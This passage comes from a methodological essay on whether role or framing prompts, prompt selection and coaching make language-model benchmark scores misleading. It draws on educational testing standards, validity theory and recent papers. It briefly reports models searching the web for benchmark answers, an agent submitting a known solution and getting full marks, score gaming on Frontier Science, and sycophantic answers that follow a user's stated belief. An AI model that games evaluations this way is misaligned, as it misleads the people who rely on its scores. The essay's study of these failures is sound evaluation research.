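The critic accepted the new wording but objected to the attitude that when GPT-3 answers wrongly, someone should adjust the question until it answers correctly. The other commenter denied trying to be fair to the model. He said he wanted questions that made sense to a person, and that "can" has several meanings. He argued that a model that fails to answer "six hundred and fifty five" when asked for two plus two has not shown any incompetence that matters. The critic pointed out that a person wouldn't give that answer either.

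Both were partly right. Clarifying an ambiguous word fixes a flaw in the test, and it would help people too. But the clarification didn't fix the bear question, and the critic could fairly say that his opponent's own experiment supported him.

Claims of ability are testable if the person making them agrees beforehand to a limit on attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper on training models to reason, sets such a limit. If a model fails a task 128 times out of 128, its true success rate is very probably below

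$$1 - 0.05^{1/128} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percent, because a model with a higher rate would fail every time in fewer than one run of 128 in twenty. The same formula gives only 26 percent for the ten failures on the bear question. Ten attempts are therefore too few to establish that GPT-3 couldn't answer it, and also too few to tell whether the added instruction made things worse.

This limit covers repeated attempts with one prompt. To cover rewording too, the defender has to list the acceptable prompts before testing and accept the result if all of them fail. The claim is then only about those prompts, so it is weaker than "no prompt will ever work," but an experiment can refute it.

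Researchers who use language models to analyse data face a related problem. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, warn of "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) and recommend that researchers register their prompts in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) considers ordinary registration insufficient. A researcher can still try prompts privately on an existing model and register the one that works best. Nobody can do that with a model that doesn't exist yet, which is a good reason to fix the prompt before the next release. Kosch and Feger's main advice, to avoid language models for most data analysis, doesn't apply to capability evaluations, where the model is what is being studied.

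### From a role to coaching

A student prompt may not stay as short as the one in the invented example. An evaluator who is pleased with a small gain might keep going and arrive at something like this, also invented:

> You are a brilliant student taking a mathematics test. Rule out the implausible options first and never leave a question blank. When you count a range of numbers, remember to add one.

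In the prompt, "brilliant" is praise, "mathematics" is a subject cue, and the second sentence is advice on exam strategy. The last sentence nearly gives away the answer to the question about the numbers from 30 to 90. Calling the whole paragraph "a student prompt" makes it sound as harmless as the single sentence it was expanded from. People have long argued about coaching in human testing too.

Exam strategy can change a model's score without changing what the model knows. Davis's prompt, for example, let GPT-3 reply "I don't know". When he tried some of the same questions under the original prompt, which did not suggest that reply, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the questions where it had previously said it didn't know. On those questions, Davis's prompt would score higher on a test that deducts marks for errors and the same on one that doesn't.

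An evaluator can answer this objection by using only the first sentence of the prompt, which contains no help even if longer versions sometimes do. An evaluator can also remove the parts one at a time and measure the score after each removal. If the gain disappears when "remember to add one" is removed, the student role did not cause it. Subject cues are harder to judge than they look because the original MMLU header already names the subject, so critics who object to "mathematics" in a student prompt should object to it there too.

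### The strong claim and the weak claim

These objections could support the strong claim that any framing is cheating, or the weaker claim that a framing misleads readers if the evaluator tuned it or did not disclose it.

The strong claim, that framing disqualifies a result, is very hard to maintain. Every evaluation uses some prompt, so the claim would disqualify GPT-3's failures along with its successes. The critics' own tests had a framing too. Marcus and Davis wrote many of their examples in the second person because AI Dungeon "prefers that", and a story about a thirsty person with a cold who can't smell a drink makes an unhappy ending likely. The person who retested the prompts on GPT-4 also began with an instruction to answer in 50 words or less, mostly to save time.

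A defender of the strong claim might fall back on a rule that evaluators send only the question. This rule is clear and would make cheating by preamble impossible, but the prompt still wouldn't be neutral, because even a question alone has a format. The rule would also forbid a harmless request to answer with a single letter.

Some prompts are unfair even if no prompt is neutral. Including the answer key in the prompt, for example, is cheating. An objection to all framing fails because it would condemn every score, so critics need to say what is wrong with a particular framing, such as that it gives hints or that the evaluator chose it after seeing the results.

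The weak claim still holds, because a reader who sees 73 percent and assumes a bare prompt will expect too much from the model, which scores 70 with that prompt. Publishing the final wording solves that problem but doesn't show whether the evaluator tuned it. Another laboratory could rerun the published prompt and get 73 again, even if the evaluator had picked it from fifty candidates because it scored highest. Readers also need to know how many prompts the evaluator tried and how the others scored. This applies as much to a plain prompt chosen this way as to one that mentions a student.

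## The view that it depends on what the score is used to claim

Even if an evaluator fully discloses the student sentence, that the model scored 73 percent with it and 70 percent without it, and that nobody tried a third prompt, readers can still disagree about which score to believe. The third view holds that their question is incomplete because the two scores are evidence about different things.

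### Validating claims instead of tests

This way of thinking comes from educational testing. *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) recounts how psychologists between 1920 and 1950 judged a test mainly by its correlation with an outside measure, such as job performance. But a correlation can arise for an incidental reason. In one example Shepard cites, arm length predicted how fast people packed goods on an assembly line, but only because of the arbitrary distance between their seats and the materials.

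Later theorists stopped treating validity as a permanent property of a test. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, whom Shepard quotes, wrote that researchers validate "an interpretation of data arising from a specified procedure". The procedure includes how examinees prepare and how the tester gives the test, which for a language model includes the prompt. The bare score and the framed score therefore come from two procedures, and evidence for an interpretation of one doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

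Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, describes an argument-based approach to validation. Whoever uses a score writes out the claim and the inferences and assumptions needed to reach it from the test responses. Validation then means checking whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning benchmarks. They write the basic structure as

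$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the inference. The measurement might be "this model scored 73 percent on a law test with the student sentence", and the inference "this model knows law". The assumptions then have to include that the model did not train on the questions, that there were enough of them, and that they represent law reasonably well. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the inference, listing the conditions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports.

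Following Kane, they compare these steps to the spans of a bridge, because the whole inference can fail if one step does. The narrowest claim needs only the step from the tested questions to new questions of the same kind. Broader claims need further steps, first to other benchmarks, then to the ability in general, and then to a decision such as which model to use.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss language models briefly and cautiously. They think capability tests can be useful, because people want to know how a model will do across many tasks. But an ability such as legal reasoning is a theoretical property that no benchmark measures directly, so a claim about it also requires a theory of what the ability involves. They warn that factors irrelevant to the ability are hard to detect because they can help or hinder performance. The student framing might add such a factor, or it might remove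 one by clearing up a misunderstanding. Freiesleben and Zezulka do not discuss role prompts, and their two detailed cases concern image recognition and the prediction of teenagers' lives. Applying their framework to the student sentence therefore extends their work.

On a rival account, validity is a property of the test itself, and a test is valid if the ability it targets causes the scores. Someone who holds this account could object that the framing strengthens or weakens that causal link regardless of what the evaluator claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary. The objection is also incomplete, because the evaluator still has to say whether the score should be caused by the most the model can do or by what it tends to do without the framing.

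### Four claims, one prompt

Carro and colleagues list the objective of an evaluation separately from its prompt technique. The possible objectives they name include measuring capabilities, comparing systems on a large scale and understanding patterns of behaviour. An evaluator can therefore document a prompt completely without saying what the score is for. The student framing affects four common claims differently.

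Telling the model it is a student taking a test can help show what the model can do at best. If the sentence reveals nothing about the questions, and the evaluator did not choose it because of how the model scored on them with it, a score of 73 percent is good evidence that the model can reach about 73 percent. The lower score without the sentence doesn't count against this.

The claim that a model can do *no better* than 73 percent is much harder to support, as one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's cases shows. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams tried to predict how 15-year-olds were doing at school and at home, using surveys of about 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that concluding such outcomes are unpredictable would require sufficiently varied methods, enough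 data and no important missing information. Later interviews found that one child got better grades than predicted because of strong support from outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

A claim about the upper limit of a model's ability needs similar support. An evaluator would have to try a wide range of prompts, tools and settings before treating the best result as the limit. Testing a bare prompt, with and without a sentence telling the model it is a student, is not enough.

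How much evidence to demand also depends on how serious a mistake would be, as Freiesleben and Zezulka argue about benchmarks generally. An evaluator checking whether a model could do something dangerous should worry more about a score that is too low, which is a reason to try the framing. For a customer choosing a model to rely on, a score that is too high is probably worse.

**How the model behaves by default.** The framing makes the score weaker evidence for this claim. A test can predict future performance only if its questions are a fair sample of the situations the claim covers. Users don't usually tell the model that it is a student before asking a question, so 73 percent describes a situation that most of them will never be in. The model might score the same without the framing, but the evaluator could learn this only by running the bare prompt, and could then report that result instead.

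However, if a company builds an exam-practice app and puts the student sentence in its system message, the framed score is the right one for that app, and the bare score would be misleading. The bare prompt is also an imperfect measure of default behaviour, since few users send four lettered options followed by "Answer:". For this claim, the best prompt is the one that most resembles actual use.

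When scores are used to claim that one model is better than another, the student framing is neutral if it changes both scores by about the same amount. It distorts the comparison if the evaluator uses it for only one model, and it can do so even when both models get identical prompts. Suppose the student sentence raises model A's score from 70 to 73 percent while model B stays at 72. B is ahead with the bare prompt, and A is ahead with the framing. Both rankings are correct for their prompts, but it would be wrong to claim that A is better without saying which prompt was used.

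Some evidence suggests that rankings hold up better than scores when conditions change. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark, by imitating the original collection method. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. In the competition on teenagers' lives, however, resampling the test data changed the winner for school grades more than half the time. Rankings seem to be stable when models are far apart and unstable when they are close, so a change of prompt could overturn a two-point lead like B's. Both examples involve changes to the test data, not to a prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of prompts.

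The framing may help a little when the score is used to compare a model with people, because it gives the model information that human candidates already have. This makes the test conditions more alike, but it doesn't make the scores mean the same thing. When an applicant does well on an entrance exam, a university infers that the applicant will probably cope with the course, and it can check this inference against the records of earlier students. Those records cover human students, so they can't support the same inference about a language model. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with other researchers that nobody should simply apply human tests to language models, since it is unclear whether people and models can be meaningfully compared. The framing is therefore fairly harmless when the claim is that the model got more questions right than the average applicant, but it doesn't help show that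 the model is as capable as a good applicant.

### What the evaluator meant to measure

If the verdict depends on what the score is used to claim, so does the meaning of cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, adopted a definition in late 2025 that is consistent with this view. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, because that is what matters for the validity of a measurement. A model can therefore cheat without breaking any rule in its prompt, whether or not it should have known better.

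In one of the center's examples, Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent. The searching meant that the score no longer measured what the evaluator intended, even though looking something up is normally a sensible way to answer a question.

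The center was writing about models that exploit loopholes, so applying its definition to evaluators' prompts is an inference. It seems a reasonable one, because a prompt can also let a model reach the right answer in a way the test was meant to rule out. The student sentence doesn't do this when an evaluator wants to know whether a model can count from 30 to 90, since the model still has to count. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the model recognizes an exam question without help, the sentence gives the model some of the help the test was meant to exclude.

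The definition works less well for prompts, though. A model that searches for the answers acts against someone else's intentions, but the evaluator who adds the student sentence is the person whose intentions count, and could always say that the prompt did what it was meant to do. The definition is useful only if the intent is public, either because the test's designers described what the test measures or because the evaluator told readers the intent before running it.

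In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a standard called protocol validity, which relies less on anyone's state of mind. Under this standard, a score supports a claim about a capability only if the whole testing procedure keeps that capability necessary for success. They describe failures as a chain in which the procedure exposes a shortcut, the system exploits it, and the resulting score misleads readers about the capability.

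In one case described by Shao and colleagues, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) had to find an efficient network for sorting numbers. The task description mentioned a published optimal network with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that design and received full marks, and the record of its work contained no independent search. The agent may not have broken any rule, but Shao and colleagues stress that ordinary, permitted actions can still invalidate a measurement.

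They measure the damage by subtraction:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here the first score is obtained with the shortcut, and the second is obtained on the same task without it. Across 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks, the researchers found the worst problems on a few tests. On one of these, Frontier Science, 67 percent of the records contained evidence of both exposed shortcuts and systems gaming the score. The gap between the two scores ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 means that the shortcut accounted for the entire score. The researchers could calculate the gap only where a suitable comparison existed, so these figures may not be typical. A language model also made the initial judgments, although the researchers checked them against the original records.

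The student sentence appears to break this chain at the first step, because it exposes nothing that could replace knowledge of the subject. The formula is less helpful, because it can measure inflation only after someone has decided which condition is the proper one, and that decision depends on the claim the score is used to support. With the invented scores, G is 0.73 − 0.70 = 0.03 if the bare prompt is the intended condition. If the evaluator intended to test the model under exam conditions, 73 percent is the intended score and there is nothing to subtract.

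### Familiarisation, coaching and cheating

People who prepare students for exams have had to make similar distinctions for decades. Preparation can raise a score by teaching the subject, in which case the higher score is accurate. It can also familiarise students with the format, so that a student who knows the material doesn't lose marks over a confusing answer sheet. A third kind, which critics of coaching usually have in mind, teaches tricks that exploit weaknesses in the test, such as choosing the longest option when in doubt. This raises the score without making the student better at the subject. Cheating goes further, by giving students the actual questions or changing their answers.

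Mehrens's *Preparing Students To Take Standardized Achievement Tests* (1989) presents a scale of seven practices that he had developed with John Kaminski. They considered the first always ethical, the second typically ethical and the last two never ethical. They thought that where to draw the line among the other three depends on what people want to infer from the scores. For the most common inferences, which concern a broad area of skill, Mehrens draws it between the third and the fourth. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the original scale, gives a rough counterpart for prompts.

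| Classroom practice | Acceptable? | Rough counterpart in a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General teaching, without reference to the test | Always | None (closest to a model's training) |
| 2. Teaching test-taking skills | Typically | "Never leave a question blank" |
| 3. Teaching objectives common to many tests | For most inferences | General notes on arithmetic |
| 4. Teaching the specific objectives of this test | Not for most inferences | Notes on the exact topics tested |
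| 5. The same, in the format of the test | Not for most inferences | Worked examples on those topics, in the same format |
| 6. Practice on a parallel version of the test | Never | Solved questions from a sister test |
| 7. Practice on the test itself | Never | The test questions with their answers |

The student sentence belongs at the second point or slightly before it, because it only tells the model what kind of situation it is in and doesn't teach a test-taking skill. Giving human test takers that sort of information is normal good practice. The *Code of Fair Testing Practices* (2004) from NCME, a professional body for educational measurement, gives test developers and users guidance in four areas, one of which is informing test takers.

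The solved questions in a few-shot MMLU prompt also belong at the fifth point of the scale, and arguably the sixth, which makes a method that evaluators have used openly since 2020 look far more suspect than the student sentence. This is probably because the scale was made for a different danger. Mehrens worries about teachers who spend their lessons on the narrow content of one test, so that scores no longer reflect the broader subject. Five solved questions can't teach a model much law. The scale is therefore better evidence that the student sentence is mild than that everything further down is wrong.

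Popham's *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices* (1991) proposed two standards for test preparation. It must not violate the ethics of the teaching profession, and it must not raise scores without also raising students' mastery of the subject. Taken literally, the second standard rules out the student framing. Telling a model that it is a student taking a test can't improve its command of arithmetic, so any increase in its score would come without greater mastery.

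But Popham applied the standard less literally. He approved of short lessons in general test-taking, such as how to make calculated guesses and divide up the time, although these teach nothing about the subject either. He approved because students who have met different kinds of test are less likely to be intimidated by an unfamiliar question, so their scores reflect what they know more accurately. By this reasoning, a gain without mastery is acceptable if the earlier score was too low, and unacceptable if it was already accurate. Defenders and critics of the student framing disagree about whether a model's score without the framing is too low, so Popham's standards clarify the dispute but don't settle it.

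Part of Popham's argument also doesn't apply to language models. He objected to bad preparation partly because students who appear to have mastered a topic may not get the teaching they need, but adding a sentence to a model's prompt doesn't deprive it of teaching. His other concern, that inflated scores create a deceptive picture, applies to models too.

Popham asked 172 teachers, administrators and school board members about five kinds of test preparation at three workshops in 1989 and 1990. In every group, at least 95 percent approved of general test-taking lessons. Between 6 and 36 percent, depending on the group, also approved of practice with questions copied from the test currently in use, which Popham called an outright example of cheating. The respondents may not represent the whole profession, but the result suggests that educators widely accepted general lessons and disagreed surprisingly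 often about using current test questions.

Official rules are stricter about disclosing test material. Sacramento State's *Test Security* quotes the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American reference on the subject, which tells testers to remove opportunities to gain scores "by fraudulent means" and to protect test materials at all times. An evaluator who pastes the answer key into a prompt does what these rules are meant to prevent. The student sentence discloses no test material, so it isn't cheating in this sense, even if it makes a score misleading.

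### Choosing the claim after seeing the score

Because a score can be fair evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, an evaluator can defend any prompt by finding a claim to match, but that claim may be trivial. For example, a perfect score with the answer key in the prompt supports the claim that the model can copy an answer, but not any of the four claims about ability, default behaviour, ranking or comparison with people, so this defence doesn't help the evaluator.

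A more serious problem arises when an evaluator can choose between several defensible claims after seeing the scores. Suppose the evaluator runs both prompts, then reports the framed score as what the model can do if that score is higher, or the bare score as how the model normally behaves if that one is higher. Either claim would be defensible by itself, but the evaluator would always publish the larger number.

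Some of the advantage would be pure luck. Imagine that the framing makes no real difference, and that each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The higher of the two scores will then overstate the true value by an average of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.1$$

points. The bias would be smaller if the errors were correlated, as they probably would be when both prompts use the same questions, but it would not disappear unless the errors were identical.

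The obvious remedy is to state the claim before running the test. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) recommends something close to this. An evaluator should first specify the claimed capability, then work out what it requires, and then ask whether the proposed test can distinguish a system that has the capability from one that merely imitates it. Telling the model it is a student would be acceptable if the stated aim were "We want to know the highest score this model can reach without help on the content," but not if it were "We want to know how it answers when a user sends only the question." Kalaitzidis demonstrates the procedure on a single proposal about machines that learn on their own, so the case for it still rests on argument, without evidence that it makes evaluations more accurate.

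Freiesleben and Zezulka's method is compatible with this remedy, because when researchers revise the inference in its last step, they weaken the claim to fit the evidence. A researcher who began with "this model knows law" may retreat to "this model answers law questions well when told it is taking a test". A researcher who moves from a claim about default behaviour to one about maximum ability, because the framed score looked better, is replacing the original claim with a different one. The new claim needs its own conditions and evidence, and preferably a new set of questions.

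Even an evaluator who keeps to a stated claim can't control what others do with the number. In *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin contrast the interpretations that test developers intend with those that people make when they receive the results. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek thinks the word "validity" adds to the confusion, because it covers the support both for what a score means and for what people do with it. A score of 73 percent obtained with the student framing could be excellent evidence of what a model can do at best, but still be a bad basis for choosing a model that will never see the framing. Freiesleben and Zezulka also distinguish interpretation from use, but they want validation to cover both.

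Cizek's separation makes it easier to assign responsibility. The evaluator has to show that the score means what the report claims, and a buyer who uses the score for another purpose has to justify that use. But an evaluator who publishes "73 percent" in the headline and puts the student sentence in an appendix makes the buyer's mistake very likely. Writing "73 percent when told it was a student taking a test, 70 percent otherwise" would make it less likely, though people who repeat the figure may still leave out the second half.

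## Whether the framing gives the model information about the answers

The elicitation argument depends on the student sentence giving the model no information about the questions, and most critics accept that it gives none. They are probably right about that sentence, but some prompts do give such information even though they stay the same from one question to the next.

### What a fixed sentence can reveal

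Suppose an evaluator writes "You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test" without looking at the answer key and puts it before all 200 items of a test. On the item about the numbers from 30 to 90, the correct option is C. If the test's designer had listed 61 as option A instead, the evaluator would have sent exactly the same sentence. Words that would be the same whichever option was correct can't help anyone work out which one it is. In the notation of information theory,

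$$I(c\,; A_i \mid q_i) = 0$$

Here c is the sentence, q is the question in item i, and A is its correct option. The quantity I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

This holds only if the evaluator chooses the sentence independently of the answer key. Using identical words for every item is not enough, because an evaluator could paste the full key ("1 C, 2 A, 3 D" and so on) into every prompt.

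A fixed sentence can also convey facts about the test as a whole. The phrase "multiple-choice test" suggests that exactly one option is correct, so a model that finds both B and C defensible has a reason to compare them again instead of answering "both". Four lettered options already suggest this, so the student sentence probably adds little information.

Other facts about the test can help a model more. Suppose C is correct on 80 of the 200 items instead of the expected 50. The advice "when in doubt, choose C" would then let a guessing model score about 40 percent instead of 25. Justifying that advice requires counting the letters in the key, so it fails the independence condition even though it doesn't reveal the answer to any single item.

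Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a real case of this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, a study of programs that automatically rewrite prompts to raise a model's score. In one test of logic puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to decide whether each of three characters was telling the truth. Occasionally the clues don't determine the answer and "unknown" is correct, but the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown".

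One of the automatically written prompts included the false claim that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". When the researchers tested the prompt's eight sections separately, they found that the section with this claim mattered most. They call the trick prevalence hacking because it raises the score by steering the model away from a rare answer.

A false instruction can raise a model's score without giving it information about any particular puzzle. Suppose "unknown" is correct on 10 of 100 puzzles, and a model gives that answer 30 times, 8 of them correctly. If the instruction forbids that answer, the model loses those 8 points. If it then solves 15 of the 22 puzzles where "unknown" was wrong, its score rises by 7 points overall.

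The student sentence might have a mild form of this effect, because exam questions usually have definite answers. If a test offers "cannot be determined" as an option but it is rarely correct, an evaluator should check whether the framing simply makes the model choose it less often.

### A ladder of help

The table below lists kinds of help a prompt can contain, from least to most revealing. The examples are invented and refer to the counting question.

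| Kind of help | Example | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a student taking a test." | A situation |
| Format | "Exactly one of the four options is correct." | A fact about every item |
| Subject | "The questions are about arithmetic." | The topic |
| Strategy tip | "Rule out implausible options before you choose." | A general method for taking tests |
| Worked example | "How many whole numbers are there from 5 to 9, counting both ends? Answer: 5." | A method for this kind of question |
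| Item hint | "On the question about 30 to 90, 60 is a common mistake." | One option to discard |
| Answer | "On the question about 30 to 90, the answer is C." | The correct option |

"You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test" combines a role with a little information about the format.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the last two kinds of help. Choosing among four equally likely options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the answer supplies both. The hint leaves three options, so it supplies log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. For a model guessing at random, the hint would raise the chance of a correct answer from 25 percent to about 33 percent.

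An evaluator can write everything up to and including the worked example without seeing the test items, as long as the example comes from somewhere else. Writing the hint or the answer requires the item and its key. The clearest place to draw the line for cheating therefore seems to be between the worked example and the hint. Worked examples still help with the subject matter, so an evaluator who uses them can't claim that the prompt contains no task-specific information.

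The order reflects how much the words reveal, which may differ from how much they raise the score. Melcer and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which prompts with wrong or random solved examples often did about as well as prompts with correct ones. If those results hold, some solved examples help mainly by showing the model the format, and a plain description of the format might do almost as well.

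A real prompt can also sound more suspicious than it is. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) mentions that OpenAI's researchers put the heading "READING COMPREHENSION ANSWER KEY" before the examples when they tested GPT-3 on a question-answering task. The heading doesn't contain any answers and only shows a base model what kind of document to continue.

### Framing that leans towards an answer

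Researchers also use "framing" for wording that favours a particular answer. Such wording can change scores a great deal, but those results are weak evidence about the effect of telling a model it is a student taking a test.

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short cases from law, medicine and finance. In one case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the correct legal category is "courts". The neutral version of the question is which of the listed categories applies. Other versions suggest one category, as in "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?"

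On multiple-choice items, the models scored between 55 and 62 percent with neutral questions. They scored 70 to 90 percent when the wording favored the correct option and 48 to 62 percent when it favored a wrong one. Two models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, scored a point or two higher with the misleading wording than with the neutral question.

The kind of misleading wording also mattered. Mistral 7B's accuracy was only 27.5 percent when the question named a wrong option, but 85.2 percent, far above its neutral score, when the question included a reason that favoured a wrong option. This surprisingly high score could be explained if the multiple-choice questions still named the correct category, as the paper's yes-or-no example of this version does.

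Kim and colleagues tested only direct answers from open models, so models that reason before answering may be less easily led. More importantly, they had to know that "courts" was correct to write the helpful version, whereas an evaluator can write the student sentence without knowing any answers. The gains from naming the correct option therefore come from item hints, and citing them as the effect of giving a model a role would be a mistake.

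A second experiment shows why identical wording is not a reliable safeguard. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) asked seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to judge each of 2,000 statements from a fact-checking collection three times. In one version the user added, "I know that this statement is factually correct." In another the user claimed to know that it was incorrect, and in the neutral version the user claimed not to know.

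Compared with the neutral version, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by more than 35 percent when the user called the statement correct and fell by nearly 30 percent when the user called it incorrect. Most of the models followed this pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more accurate with either claim than with the neutral version, so its gains can't have come simply from agreeing with the user.

All 2,000 statements were true, so a model that always agreed with the user would score 100 percent in the first version and zero in the second. The sentence "I know that this statement is factually correct" was the same for every item, but on this test it revealed every answer. If half the statements had been false, it would have misled the model as often as it helped. Whether a prompt leaks answers can therefore depend on the answer key as well as the prompt's wording.

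A role could also bias a model towards a particular answer. "You are a sceptical student" might make a model answer "false" more often on a true-or-false test, which would raise its score if most of the statements were false. The word "student" alone creates no obvious bias of this kind. An evaluator can check by shuffling the options, or balancing the true and false statements, and seeing whether the gain remains.

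### What leaks when an evaluator picks the best prompt

An evaluator can let the key influence a score without writing any of it into a prompt. Suppose the evaluator drafts 20 harmless prompts, one about a student, another about a candidate and so on, then runs them all on the same 200 items and reports the highest score. Suppose also that all 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70 percent. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its random error, is

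$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The evaluator should therefore expect to report about 76 percent for a model whose true accuracy is 70.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all 20 prompts face the same items. If the items happen to suit the model, every score rises together, and choosing among the prompts gains nothing from that. When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the expected excess is

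$$k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where k depends on the number of prompts. The table gives the excess in percentage points, with an invented correlation of 0.75 in the last column.

| Prompts tried | k | Excess if errors are independent | Excess if ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

Even with the correlated errors, picking the best of 20 equally good prompts produces as large a gain as the hypothetical rise from 70 to 73 percent.

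A choice among 20 prompts can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, while a key to 200 four-option items holds 400 bits if each letter is equally likely. Although 4.3 bits would cover the full answers to only about two items, the choice can add six points, or 12 items, because the evaluator needs to know only how many items each prompt got right by luck, not which ones. The model doesn't learn any answers, and its expected score with the winning prompt on new items would be 70 percent again.

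*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) makes this connection precise. It shows that the bias from choosing which result to report has an upper limit, which depends on the mutual information between the choice and the results. With 20 prompts, a standard inequality for normally distributed errors puts the limit at

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 20} \approx 7.9$$

percentage points, a little above the six points expected with independent errors.

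The limit applies to a single choice from a list that the evaluator wrote beforehand. The prompt can contain more information about the answers if the evaluator reads the questions the model got wrong, adds advice, reruns the test and repeats this several times. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews work on this problem. Ordinary statistics assumes that researchers choose an analysis independently of the data, which is no longer true when each step depends on earlier results. Limiting how much information the earlier steps reveal also limits the bias. Ten rounds of choosing among 20 prompts can carry up to 43 bits, and freely written advice can carry far more, since 200 letters can hold the whole answer key.

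Perez and colleagues raised the concern about prompt selection in 2021. They objected that researchers who claimed language models could learn a task from only a few examples had often used many additional labelled examples to choose the prompt. To find out how much this mattered, they tested nine models on factual questions, such as where Dante was born. They had about 12 candidate prompts for each type of fact and tried to choose the best one using only five examples.

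Prompts chosen this way scored only slightly better than randomly chosen ones, and 5 to 7 points lower than the prompts with the best accuracy on additional examples. For the largest GPT-3 model, one method found the best prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models could do with a few examples.

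Their gap of 5 to 7 points differs from the six points calculated above because the candidate prompts in their experiment differed in quality. Some of the gap probably reflects better prompts and some of it luck. Even so, an evaluator who chose the student sentence by testing 20 prompts on 200 labelled items should not present the result as the model's performance with no examples.

Using separate test items removes the bias that luck introduces. The evaluator chooses a prompt on a development set, then runs only that prompt on items that were not used to choose it. Official guidance for evaluators also recommends this. In the example with 20 equally good prompts, the winner's expected score on the new items is 70 percent. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, propose a similar procedure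 for researchers who use models to label texts, with separate steps for exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it. They also advise setting an accuracy target beforehand, which gives researchers a reason to stop adjusting the prompt. This no longer works if the evaluator looks at the test score and then goes back to try another prompt.

Testing a prompt on separate puzzles doesn't always show whether it gives the model information about the answers. Melcer and colleagues measured accuracy on puzzles they hadn't used to develop the prompts, and the instruction never to accept "unknown" still helped. But these puzzles came from the same collection, so "unknown" was rarely the correct answer there either. Detecting that kind of help requires a test with a different mix of answers.

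Their other results suggest that the gains from searching for prompts aren't all due to luck or leakage. On the same puzzles, a program that tried five rewrites at each step and kept the best one did significantly better on the separate questions than a program that accepted every rewrite. The researchers also gave the programs wrong answers to learn from, and final accuracy didn't fall significantly on any of three tests. Some of these comparisons involved only five runs each, though, and could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers explain this by saying that the rewriting mostly improves general instructions and rarely uses insights from a particular question.

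Published prompts also do not always inflate a model's score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compares the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, with their scores under many other prompts. The Qwen3 model's published score was unusually high on one search test, while the BGE family's published scores were unusually low on several tests.

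### An Ancient Greek exercise with rules about cheating

In April 2026, Daniel Filan had to decide what counts as cheating in a contest based on his Ancient Greek homework. He was using Claude Opus 4.6 to write out answers to the exercises in his textbook. One early exercise was to fill in the blanks in short sentences from a list of words. Claude made mistakes that Filan could spot after a week of study, but it could correct them given fairly specific hints. On 7 April he challenged people who knew no Greek to get a fully correct answer out of Opus 4.6, and he later offered $100 and a textbook to the first to succeed.

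Filan later explained the catch in *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*. The accent on an Ancient Greek word can change depending on the words around it. "Greek" is Ἑλληνικός by itself, but in Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος ("Greek word"), the accent on the first word slopes the other way. When Claude filled in the blanks, it changed some accents and left others as they appeared in the list.

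When Filan translated the passage into English and asked Opus 4.6 to translate it back, the model got all the accents right, though it made another small error that he compared to confusing "a" with "an". This is good evidence that the original exercise understated what the model could do.

Filan's rules distinguished several degrees of help:

| Help given to Claude | Filan's verdict |
|---|---|
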